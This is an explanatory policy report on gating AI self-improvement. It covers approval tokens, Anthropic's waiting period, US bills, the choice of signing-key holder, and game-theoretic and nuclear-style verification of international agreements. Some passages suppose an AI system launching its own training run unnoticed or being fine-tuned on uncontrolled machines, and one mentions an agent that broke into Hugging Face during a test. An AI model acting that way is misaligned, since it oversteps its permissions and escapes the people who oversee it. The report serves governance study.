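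*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats finding hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips as a separate problem from checking known sites. It suggests whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work, which governments could begin without new technology. Their success would depend on how many people knew about a training run and how loyal those people were. They would therefore be more likely to expose a secret frontier project, which might need hundreds of employees, than a small fine-tune, which might need only one.

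None of these measurements comes from a contest in which one team hides a training run and another tries to find it. Such a test would be fairly cheap at small scale. An operator could disguise some training jobs as simulations or customer requests, and investigators could see how many they could find. Until somebody does this, there is no figure for dishonest operators comparable to the 95% figure for honest ones.

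### A gate on the largest runs only

A gate with all these gaps might still be worth having. The original training in the example would take 25 years on 100 chips, and an AI system training a larger successor would need a data centre that satellites can see and inspectors can visit. Few organisations own such sites. If the most dangerous abilities appear first in models from the largest runs, a gate on those runs could delay those models and give the oversight body time to test each one.

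The argument depends on small runs being unable to produce the same abilities. It fails if a developer, a thief or the AI system itself can take a nearly dangerous model to an uncontrolled machine and make it dangerous by fine-tuning it. Encrypting the weights would help against theft, but not if a developer had already published the model. A gate on large runs would therefore also have to control the release of the models they produce.

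The threshold also fails if many small improvements add up, though it is uncertain whether they can. SEAL's small fine-tunes improved a model, but only at answering questions about short passages. If each fine-tune made the next one more effective, a system could improve a great deal while every run stayed below the threshold. If the gains soon levelled off, as they did for the Darwin Gödel Machine when the original agent made all the changes, the system would eventually need a run large enough to trigger the gate.

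Better training methods would gradually weaken even a gate that worked at first. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that required 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP today would require about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a little over three years. The oversight body could lower its threshold to keep up, but each reduction would bring more developers and more ordinary research under the rule. With 1,000 chips, a developer could finish a 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP run in 29 days and a 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP run in about seven hours.

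## Laws, bills and company rules: who could issue the token

An approval token binds a developer only if the body that issues it has the legal power to forbid a training run without one. In early December 2026, no US federal agency or European Union body had that power. The EU's AI Act makes developers of the largest models assess risks, but they can start training without permission. California, New York and Illinois have transparency laws, which also let a company train a new version of its model without approval. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says the company supported these laws because, while the dangers were still unclear, it seemed wiser to have developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents than to tell them what to do.

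The Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licences before the release of new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that several leading companies have instead signed an agreement with President Trump to police themselves. Any authority to issue tokens in the United States would therefore have to come from a new law or from the companies' own rules.

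### Anthropic's waiting period

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced the company rule closest to the gate. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that work on security, alignment and safety is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. Anthropic calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen the wait.

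Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also proposes a legal "speed limit" for all frontier developers. After training a model significantly more capable than its predecessor, a developer would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it. If such a model finished training on 1 March, its developer could not use it this way until 30 April at the earliest. Anthropic's own rule would allow this from 15 March.

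Unlike the gate, a waiting period ends without anyone's approval. This makes it much easier to administer, since nobody has to decide whether version 8 is safe, but it provides only a delay. It also restricts what version 8 does after training, whereas the gate restricts the training run itself. Version 7 could therefore still design and train version 8 once its own wait had ended.

A waiting period might not delay superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) by much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the rule into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing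 might gain a year or two. The exact figures depend on one speculative forecasting model, but the reason behind them would apply to any developer whose previous AI model is nearly as good as its new one.

Critics also object that nobody outside Anthropic can check the rule. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company itself decides which work counts as safety research and which as capabilities research. The same experiment can count as both, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

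annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a version that an outsider could check. The developer would file the hash of each checkpoint with an auditor and could use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90, because some faults take longer to find in more capable models. In an emergency, such as a harmful model already causing damage, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with it, and a standards body would then confirm or revoke the permission.

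This comes close to an approval token. If the auditor signed the hash when the wait ended, the company could set its machines not to run any checkpoint without that signature. But the proposal lets a developer keep training a checkpoint during its wait. The gate would block that training, an option annawang considered and rejected because developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and improvements in method would pile up unused until training resumed.

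### Bills to license or ban self-improvement

Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act is the closest proposal in Congress to the gate's rule. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), it would outlaw recursive self-improvement and forbid models from independently changing their main goals or the controls that confine them or shut them down. The ban would last until the government had safeguards in place and a new agency had approved the activity. The agency would license training and deployment, place independent auditors in every frontier laboratory, and regulate the advanced chips the laboratories use.

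Khanna announced the plan on 28 September 2026 but does not appear to have introduced the bill by 4 December. The published summary does not specify when a model would count as acting by itself. The ban would presumably apply if version 7 launches its training run by itself, but if an engineer reads version 7's proposal and clicks "approve", the company could argue that a person made the change. The agency's power to license all frontier training would cover both cases, so it matters more for the gate than the ban does. Its power over chips might also let it require a token check in hardware, though the summary does not include one.

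Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in late September and still in committee. It would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, generally one trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. After that, developers would need government authorisation to develop covered models and separate approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

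This bill handles small changes better than a limit on the size of each run would. It would cover version 7 because that model's original training exceeded the threshold, so modifying it during the pause would be illegal, even with the small fine-tune on the 50,000 tasks. But a small model distilled from version 7 could still fall below the threshold.

The bill relies on inspections and punishment, including up to 20 years in prison for recklessly breaking certain provisions. The threat of prison might deter a company's executives from ordering a forbidden run, but it would not stop version 7 from starting one unnoticed. A hardware check would be most useful against that kind of run.

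The bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the government intervene after something had gone wrong. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, which a supporter quoted by Lieu's office says no current law guarantees. They would also have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

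Fifteen days is long enough for version 7 to complete 15 runs like the one in the example. The bill also leaves out much of what the gate is meant to cover. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it applies only to systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during structured tests. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That breach began during a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

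To be covered by the Kill Switch Act, a system must also have cost more than $100 million in computing to train. At the $2 per chip-hour used earlier, version 7's original training cost about $44 million. The Act would therefore not cover version 7, but the Sanders–Casar bill would, even though both are meant for the most powerful systems.

### What the companies would accept

Anthropic's legislative proposal of June 2026 would require outside testing of models above a computing threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three dangers. The government could block deployment of a model that presented unacceptable risks. Amodei compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they carry passengers.

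A model can help build its successor before any customer uses it, so Amodei's November essay extends the proposal to training and use inside the company. Developers would assess a new model's risks before training it, and regulators could block the training. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, Amodei would have a qualified agency set capability thresholds and block models that passed them without matching safety and security measures. He prefers this to a cap on computing power and names the AI safety body at NIST as a possible agency.

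An agency with those powers could issue approval tokens, although Amodei does not propose using cryptography for this. Its decisions would depend on what a model could do, which nobody knows for certain before training. It might have to predict version 8's abilities from version 7's, approve the training run on that basis, and then test version 8 itself before the company committed it.

OpenAI has proposed standards for self-improvement but says they are not a licensing system. It has also described gradually raising limits on a model's intelligence as safety techniques improve, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. An issuing body could use standards to decide what to check before it signed a token. Without a licence requirement, though, a developer could go ahead if it judged that its own run met them.

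Some lawmakers think even Amodei's plan is too weak. In response to the November essay, Casar said Congress must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

### The votes in Congress

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Sanders intends to revive his bill then. But most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if every member votes. Trump has said that the technology companies will be "policing each other", the news site Common Dreams reports. A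 licensing law would therefore need either his consent or substantial Republican support.

A state could act sooner. California, for example, might create its own approving body for developers within its borders. Another bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, might prevent this. As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but one of its sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that give more protection. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. A state token would be easier to avoid than a federal one, because a company could move the run to a data centre in another state.

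### Laws about chips

None of the bills on AI models is known to require a hardware check. The Chip Security Act would require one, but only to locate chips. At the start of December, its supporters were still trying to pass it as part of the annual defence bill. Amodei supports it, along with two other chip bills, the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act. Lau and colleagues describe how a wider push for stricter export controls in the defence bill gained strength after a scandal over Nvidia's connections to Megaspeed.

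If Congress passed the Chip Security Act, an oversight body would have part of what it needs to write the chip list in a token, but it would still have no power to refuse a run. The operating licences in Representative Bill Foster's planned bill would provide a way to refuse one, though, like Petrie's, they would presumably not check what a chip computes. Congress could tie these licences to training approval by having the same agency issue both and requiring it to withhold licences from a developer that had trained without approval.

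The table compares the main texts by what they would control.

| Text | Act it covers | Who decides | When | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day rule | Using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Anthropic | Before use, after training | Company procedure |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait | The same, at every frontier developer | Congress sets the wait and an agency may extend it | Before use, after training | Law |
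| Khanna's planned bill | Self-improvement, and frontier training in general | A new agency | Before | Auditors, criminal penalties, perhaps chip rules |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Training, changing or deploying large models | A new department | Before | Inspections, fines, prison |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Running a system after a serious incident | Homeland Security | After | Fines, and shutdown controls the company builds |
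| Chip Security Act | Moving chips to forbidden places | Export authorities | After | Location checks |
| Foster's planned bill | Operating an advanced chip | A licensing authority | Before | Licences for the chips |

### Who could hold the signing key

A national agency is the most familiar choice. It could have clear legal powers, officials who answer to elected politicians, and courts to review its decisions. Its main weakness is a lack of expertise. House Speaker Mike Johnson has argued against federal rules, saying that Congress knows less about AI than the people building it. An agency could hire specialists, but it would compete for them with some of the world's richest companies. Staffing is especially important under the Sanders–Casar bill, because the pause would continue until the department was fully staffed.

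Embedded evaluators would know more about each run. These are outsiders who work inside a developer with access much like an employee's, as bank examiners do. Amodei would allow them to come from the government or from government-licensed private organisations. An evaluator could read version 7's 50,000 tasks, question the engineers and perhaps reach a decision within a day or two, without the company having to send its secrets anywhere.

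At present such evaluators can report but cannot forbid anything, and they depend on the company for access. Anthropic cannot veto the reports of METR, its main evaluator, but can require narrow redactions. Mowshowitz doubts that evaluators are getting all the access the companies promised, because even a well-meaning company wants to protect its intellectual property. He also warns that a developer could game a required risk report, and says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law while keeping another as its real policy. An evaluator who saw a developer's daily work would be harder to mislead than an agency that read only the formal documents.

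Several governments could instead share the key through a threshold signature, so that no country could approve a run alone. This would suit a treaty between rivals, but it would be slow. American officials would have to judge a Chinese company's training run, and Chinese officials an American company's, without either company revealing its methods to the other side. The officials might have to rely on hashes and a short verdict from a sealed test, which would give them much less information than an embedded evaluator has.

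| Issuing body | Delay | Expertise | Secrecy | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National agency | Probably weeks | Has to be hired | One office would hold many companies' secrets | Courts and a set procedure |
| Embedded evaluators | Perhaps days | Close knowledge of the developer | Secrets stay in the building | Needs a higher body |
| Several governments | Probably longest | Uneven between countries | Rivals would see only limited evidence | No existing court |

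These choices can be combined. The evaluators could examine version 7's request and send a recommendation to the agency, which would hold the key. For routine runs, the agency might let the evaluators sign tokens with a small budget. The 500 trial versions in two rounds of SEAL could then go ahead with one evaluator's approval, and the agency would review only the two committed models. For runs above a certain size, a treaty might require foreign signatures as well.

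Appeals would have to be quick to be useful. Mathur reports that leading American developers are often only a few months apart. A company that won its appeal after six months might therefore already have lost its lead. The agency could have to give written reasons within days, and a small panel of technically trained judges could review them. The run should wait during an appeal, because the agency can reverse a mistaken refusal but may be unable to undo a mistaken approval.

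Security fixes need different treatment because a long review would leave the faulty model in use. For example, if somebody finds that version 7 will help with a dangerous cyberattack, version 8 may be the repair. This case would suit annawang's emergency permission, provided it named one checkpoint and expired soon. The company could also withdraw version 7 during the review, though its customers would lose the service.

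### Capture by large companies

An issuing body might come to serve the companies it oversees. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, that rules written for developers with large legal teams let those developers shape the rules and keep others out. Hot Air adds that the outside auditors are so closely tied to Anthropic by funding and friendship that the company would in effect be auditing its rivals. It gives little evidence that these ties amount to control, but there are few qualified auditors. Khanna says he based his bill on talks with safety nonprofits, not on what AI executives wanted. One of those nonprofits was METR, which also evaluates Anthropic.

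Amodei replies that the rules he supports apply entirely or mostly to frontier companies, so small ones would have little to fear. A critic quoted by Hot Air disputes this. Sample legislation that Anthropic circulated in Congress reportedly sets the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about a hundredth of what the critic says today's leading models use. The laws in California and New York set it at 10<sup>26</sup>. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP costs about $14 million, which many start-ups could afford, and one of 10<sup>27</sup> costs about $1.4 billion.

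But a low threshold is not good evidence of capture, because Sanders and Casar chose the same one and nobody accuses them of protecting Anthropic. The threshold is low in order to catch models that are dangerous without being the largest. Fees proportional to the size of a run, or government funding for the review, could reduce the cost to small companies. To keep evaluators independent, all developers could pay into a common fund, and the agency could assign the evaluators and rotate them between companies.

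### Misuse by a government that holds the keys

Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. A government with the only signing key could refuse tokens to a company that had criticised it, or demand favours in return for approval. It could also approve dangerous runs for its own military or police while refusing them to everyone else.

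Amodei's June proposal tries to limit this by allowing models to be blocked only for the four listed dangers and by requiring protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In the same essay, he warns that powerful AI could help a government entrench itself, for example with automated weapons or mass surveillance. Legal limits work only while officials obey them and courts can act in time.

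Cryptography could add some protection. If an agency, a court and an independent scientific body each held a share of the key and any two could sign, a president who controlled the agency would still need the court or the scientific body to approve a secret run. The agency also couldn't block a run that the other two supported. A public log of every request and decision would expose a pattern of favouritism, although the entries would have to be vague enough to protect the companies' secrets. These measures wouldn't restrain a government that could order the chip maker to supply chips without the check.

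### Power over another country's chips

Most advanced AI chips come from American designers. If they needed American licences to operate, the US government could disable data centres in Europe, India or the Gulf during a trade dispute. Customers who feared this would have a reason to buy Huawei's chips, even slower ones, and the gate would no longer constrain them. In a sign of how China might react, its state media called Amodei's September essay on slowing AI a "Cold War playbook", according to Hot Air.

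A token that blocked only training would be less threatening than a licence for the whole chip, because a hospital abroad could keep using its approved model whatever Washington decided. But no hardware can yet reliably tell training from other work, and Foster's licence would cover everything the chip does.

Each government could also hold the key for chips on its own territory. That would remove the foreign off-switch, but each government could then approve whatever it liked, so the gate would no longer restrain a state that wanted to race ahead. Requiring signatures from several countries would restore the restraint, but it would also let a group of foreign governments block approval. If the United States and China both had to sign, each could veto the other's AI development.

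### Standards that nobody knows how to write yet

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, doubts that policymakers could design sound standards now. Amodei made a similar case about earlier years. He wrote that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that a technology's effects may become clear only when it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic feared that laws written in 2023 or 2024 would add pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. By June 2026, Amodei believed the risks were clear enough for binding rules, largely because Anthropic's models had proved so good at finding security flaws.

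Ball's doubt is harder to answer for self-modification than for cyberattacks. An agency can test whether version 8 can break into a computer, but there is no accepted test for whether version 8 will train a version 9 that people can still control. A poor standard could delay useful models or give a dangerous one an official approval that makes people less careful. The waiting period avoids this problem because it requires no judgement about safety.

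The Institute for Progress argues for preparing verification now without yet imposing limits. Governments could pay for better chip security and test ways to prove what a training run did, while leaving developers free to train. The verification system would then be ready if the standards improved or the danger grew, and if neither happened, the main loss would be the money spent on it. This may not reassure people who fear government control, because a working licence system would make limits much easier to impose in a moment of panic.

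Delay also has a downside, because the hardware takes a long time to spread. Amodei writes that the most powerful systems may soon resemble weapons-usable nuclear material more than aircraft, and that they might then need much stricter rules. If Congress reached that conclusion only at the end of 2028 and then ordered new chips, the earlier estimates imply that the chips would not be widespread before mid-2034.

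## Arms control and deterrence between rival states

A licensing agency can send inspectors into a company and take its directors to court, but nobody has that power over a state that signs an agreement and then helps its own developers break it. Such a state could supply chips without the token check, let developers use its intelligence service's laboratories to attack chips that have the check, and order everyone involved to keep quiet. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya assumes this worst case, in which a government and all its companies cheat together. They could also practise their attacks in secret on copies of the monitoring equipment and use only those that worked reliably.

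The gate probably can't make cheating impossible for an opponent like this. An agreement between rivals would have to make cheating a bad bet.

### Cheats who fear getting caught

In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) modeled this kind of opponent in computations carried out jointly by parties that distrust one another. Earlier work mostly assumed either a "semi-honest" party, which follows the rules but tries to learn secrets from the messages it sees, or a "malicious" party, which will do anything. Protection against malicious parties was usually too slow to use, so Aumann and Lindell defined a covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but does not want to get caught. They argued that this describes much of business, politics and diplomacy.

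In one protocol, one party prepares two encrypted copies of a program. The other party opens one at random to inspect it and uses the other. If the first party tampered with one copy, it is caught half the time. If there are ten copies and the second party opens nine, the chance of catching it rises to about 90%. Rerunning a random sample of training segments works on the same principle.

The protocol doesn't stop a party that accepts the risk. Cankaya's rule for applying the model to treaties is that a threat deters cheating when

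p × C > G

where p is the chance of detection, C is the cost of getting caught, and G is the expected gain. Suppose a state considers running version 7's training without a token. It values version 8 at $10 billion and expects sanctions and lost chip imports to cost it $40 billion if other states find out. Any chance of detection above 25% should deter it.

This calculation assumes that the state keeps version 8 after being caught, which is realistic because nobody could confirm that it had deleted every copy. Aumann and Lindell make the same distinction, noting that a bank robber has less to fear if he can keep the money. If detection always came early enough to stop the run, the state would gain nothing when caught, and a 20% chance of detection would be enough to deter it.

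A lasting lead would change the result more drastically. If version 8 quickly built much better successors, the state might become too powerful to punish. The penalty then matters only if detection comes in time, so the left side of the formula must also be multiplied by s, the chance that other states can still impose the penalty.

| Case | Gain (G) | Detection (p) | Penalty still possible (s) | Expected penalty (p × s × $40 billion) | Deterred? |
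|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advantage | $10 billion | 50% | 100% | $20 billion | Yes |
| Possible lasting lead | $10 billion | 50% | 20% | $4 billion | No |
| The same, with certain detection | $10 billion | 100% | 20% | $8 billion | No |
| Lasting lead worth far more | $100 billion | 100% | 100% | $40 billion | No |

In the cases in the last two rows, even perfect detection is not enough if it comes too late. Inspectors would have to find the run before it produced anything decisive, or the chips would have to prevent it.

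Self-improvement gives inspectors several chances to detect it, because AI systems need many training runs to build better ones repeatedly. If each secret run has an independent 10% chance of discovery, inspectors have an 88% chance of discovering at least one of 20 runs. But with five runs the chance is only 41%, and five might be enough for self-improvement to succeed.

### A game in which time runs out

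Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the timing problem as a game between two countries. The leader is six months ahead of the follower in AI. They agree to pause frontier development for 36 months, and each must decide whether to advance in secret. If inspectors catch one in time, the only punishment is that the other restarts its own programme and the race resumes.

Each country scores the outcomes by combining the value of surviving, the value of controlling powerful AI, the cost of development, and the risk of catastrophe. Gan sets that risk at 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances, and 40% if both advance.

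| Outcome for one country | Score |
|---|---|
| It advances and the other does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both advance | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other advances | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race and score 1.0. With monitoring, a country that cheats scores 1.0 if caught and 3.2 if not. Cheating stops paying when

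p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

which requires a detection chance of about 32%. That is a much easier target than near-certainty. But a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, so this level of monitoring protects only against a government that weighs the odds as Gan assumes.

Monitoring also costs money, and neither country will spend more on it than it gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, chips become more plentiful during the pause, with computing power doubling every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore catches up with the frozen leader sooner, and inspectors have less time to find it. Gan's formula for the chance of detection gives these values at the highest level of monitoring that both countries would pay for:

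| Months into the pause | Time for the follower to catch up | Highest affordable chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 49% |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 38% |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 33% |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 27% |

The chance drops below the necessary 32% after 18.9 months, and the agreement is no longer worth its cost, even though neither side has visibly moved. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If the honest country needs two months to restart its programme, the limit falls to 10.9 months. A commitment both sides can verify to do the same safety research during the pause extends the limit to 25.5 months by making cooperation more valuable.

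Closely matched rivals have more trouble starting an agreement. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. The two could not then start an agreement at the original cost of monitoring, but they could at half that cost.

The threat to restart also has to be believable. Gan tries the much higher risks from the scenario behind the model, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. With those risks, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than race it, so the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research has made a race more survivable.

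Gan chose the scores and costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The model also assumes that every finding is true and public, and that overtaking the frozen leader is decisive. In Gan's simulation, the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first. The general result, that a fixed level of monitoring protects less each year if computing power keeps growing, is more reliable than the specific numbers.

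RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between states as a series of games and finds that adding shared risks to the games, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), also from RAND, models how the cost of reproducing a dangerous ability falls after somebody has demonstrated it, so that more and more actors find it worth acquiring. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would therefore need other countries to join before long.

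### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper from 2025, is the most detailed plan for the monitoring that such agreements need. It divides the job into four checks:

- declared work happened as described;
- that work followed the rules;
- known data centres did nothing else;
- no hidden data centres exist.

The first two checks concern declared computing, and the last two concern undeclared computing. The paper then describes six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle contribute to all four checks.

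| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of their work | Rivals may not trust the supplier | Needs substantial research |
| Network taps | Devices compare traffic with declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware | Needs substantial research |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors check that declared jobs account for all the computing | Needs separate computers that both sides trust | Needs substantial research |
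| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations privately | Accomplices may be few and loyal | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Staff may lie convincingly | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the evidence | Already in use for other purposes |

A state that cheats will choose the method least likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 90% of the time but a hidden data centre only 15% of the time, the regime's chance of catching a cheat is close to 15%. Three independent checks that each had a 15% chance of finding the hidden site would together find it 39% of the time, which is enough for deterrence in Gan's example. But the checks may not be independent, since a state that staffed the site with loyal officers would weaken both whistleblowing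 and interviews.

The layers that could start soonest would also be the least useful against small self-modifications. The RAND plan covers work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 chips running for two months would do about 120 times as much computing as version 7's run. The paper suggests that chip features and network taps might enforce rules on smaller uses of frontier models, but that staff reports and sensors probably would not, because a small job needs few people and could fall within the sensors' margin of error.

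Physical inspection is another method available now. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors count the chips in declared data centres and install cameras to make sure none leave. It argues that wider access can often make up for immature technology. To prevent hidden sites, it proposes tracking chips from the factory onwards, since few factories make them.

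Cloud companies could probably detect a large run that a developer had split into small jobs, according to *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*. This would help against a customer who deceives its cloud provider, but much less if the provider is helping its government cheat.

Experts disagree about whether hardware checks can ever work between states. The United Nations brief reports estimates that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". It also mentions neutral data centres that rivals would build and guard together. Both sides could trust the machines there more easily, but the centres would not help them find chips elsewhere.

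### Three inspections or seven

Better instruments may not settle how much monitoring is enough. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in the security policy magazine *War on the Rocks*, describes the negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests. In early 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the United States wanted seven. The inspections mattered because seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the negotiations failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that most needed inspections.

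Suppose that instruments recorded 50 suspicious tremors a year and that one was a secret test. If inspectors chose sites at random, three inspections would find it 6% of the time and seven would find it 14% of the time. By the formula p × C > G, the penalty (C) would have to be about 17 times the gain (G) with three inspections and about 7 times with seven. The calculation shows the effect of each extra inspection, but whether a 14% chance is adequate isn't a scientific question. Daley says both governments' numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept.

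Opponents of an agreement can exploit that doubt. During the test-ban debates, they pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by detonating it in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but the country would have to find suitable rock, dig the cavity and hide the work. Opponents assumed a cheat would manage all this, while supporters stressed how hard it would be. An opponent of the gate could similarly treat every method of hiding a training run as proof that no agreement can work.

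The Soviet Union also had reason to refuse more visits, because inspectors could spy. Daley argues that AI makes this problem worse. A missile silo is easy to identify from a distance, but the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so an inspector has to look closely and may learn trade secrets. AI data centres fall between the two. They are large and visible, but the same chips may serve customers, train models and analyse intelligence. While confirming that version 7's run stayed within its budget, inspectors might learn how the developer organises its training and how quickly the country could assemble more computing power.

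Better analysis of attestations gives a state more assurance that its rival is complying, but it also reveals more about the rival's AI program. An AI system that can spot a forbidden run in a stream of attestations might also work out when the rival's next model will be ready. The rival then restricts what it shares, which leaves more doubt about its compliance and leads the other side to demand more access. Daley concludes that a more capable monitor can make agreement less likely.

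Hashes and sealed test rooms could interrupt this cycle by revealing only whether a run complied. Daley wants inspected states to be able to check exactly what these tools collect and keep, but considers them unproven against a hostile state. He also suggests that rivals test equipment together before they negotiate. An international group of scientists did this for detecting nuclear tests, and a later treaty used its methods. That work took two decades, and Daley thinks AI would need to move much faster.

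### Counting plutonium and counting chips

Nuclear inspections have a longer record than any AI proposal. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than 50 years of international monitoring and over a dozen agreements that required it. Some of this experience applies well to AI. The RAND paper notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, which suggests that rivals might also declare their data centres. Nuclear inspectors can also treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, so a state can't escape an inspection just by denying entry.

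The main method of nuclear inspection is harder to copy for AI. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) start with a country's opening stock of nuclear material, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what is there. A shortage means that material may have gone to a weapons programme. The IAEA treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb.

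An inventory of weights would not reveal a theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place. A model with 405 billion weights takes up 810 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Most proposals therefore count chips instead. Encrypting the weights would help, but one leak could produce any number of usable copies.

A chip count also becomes less useful as chips and training methods improve, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little. According to the RAND paper, probably no regime could therefore prevent violations indefinitely, and verification is mainly a way to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

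Enforcement would also be harder. The IAEA refers serious cases to the United Nations Security Council, where China and the United States can each veto a penalty. An AI agreement between them would therefore need penalties that each could impose alone, such as restarting its own programme or cutting off trade.

### When a check fails

All these calculations assume that inspectors can recognise cheating. Suppose they repeat one minute of version 7's run and get a different hash from the recorded one. The cause may be fraud, one of the occasional chip errors described earlier, or a bug in the checking software. Cankaya expects inspectors to screen millions of jobs a day. If even one honest job in a million failed the check, they would see several false alarms daily.

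A state that treated every alarm as a violation would soon leave the agreement, but ignoring alarms would give cheats a ready excuse. Aumann and Lindell require protocols in their model to have almost no chance of accusing an honest party, because otherwise a party that got caught could blame a technical fault. To handle computers that crash partway through, they have each party save its work to disk, so that an honest one can restart and continue. A machine that crashed and also lost its disk at the critical moment would then look very suspicious.

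Repeating the failed check on other machines would show whether the inspectors' own equipment was wrong. But it could not distinguish an error in the original run from a record the company had falsified, because every honest repeat would disagree with the record in both cases. To tell them apart, investigators would need other evidence. They could test the chip for faults and check whether other segments from that chip also failed. An error that changed one number at random would be easier to excuse than one that matched training on a different set of tasks.

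Cankaya argues that the parties should agree on this procedure in advance and that it must end in a finding of either error or malice. The RAND paper suggests possible steps, in rising order of severity:

1. Ask the inspected state for an explanation.
2. Investigate the particular machines and records.
3. Demand closer access, limited to the suspicious work.
4. Require a temporary halt at the data centre.
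5. Impose part of the penalty while doubt remains.

For the gate, a halt could simply mean keeping version 8 out of use until the investigation ends. This would be much less provocative than shutting down a rival's data centre, and the state would not benefit from delay. Deadlines would still matter if the company might have made secret copies.

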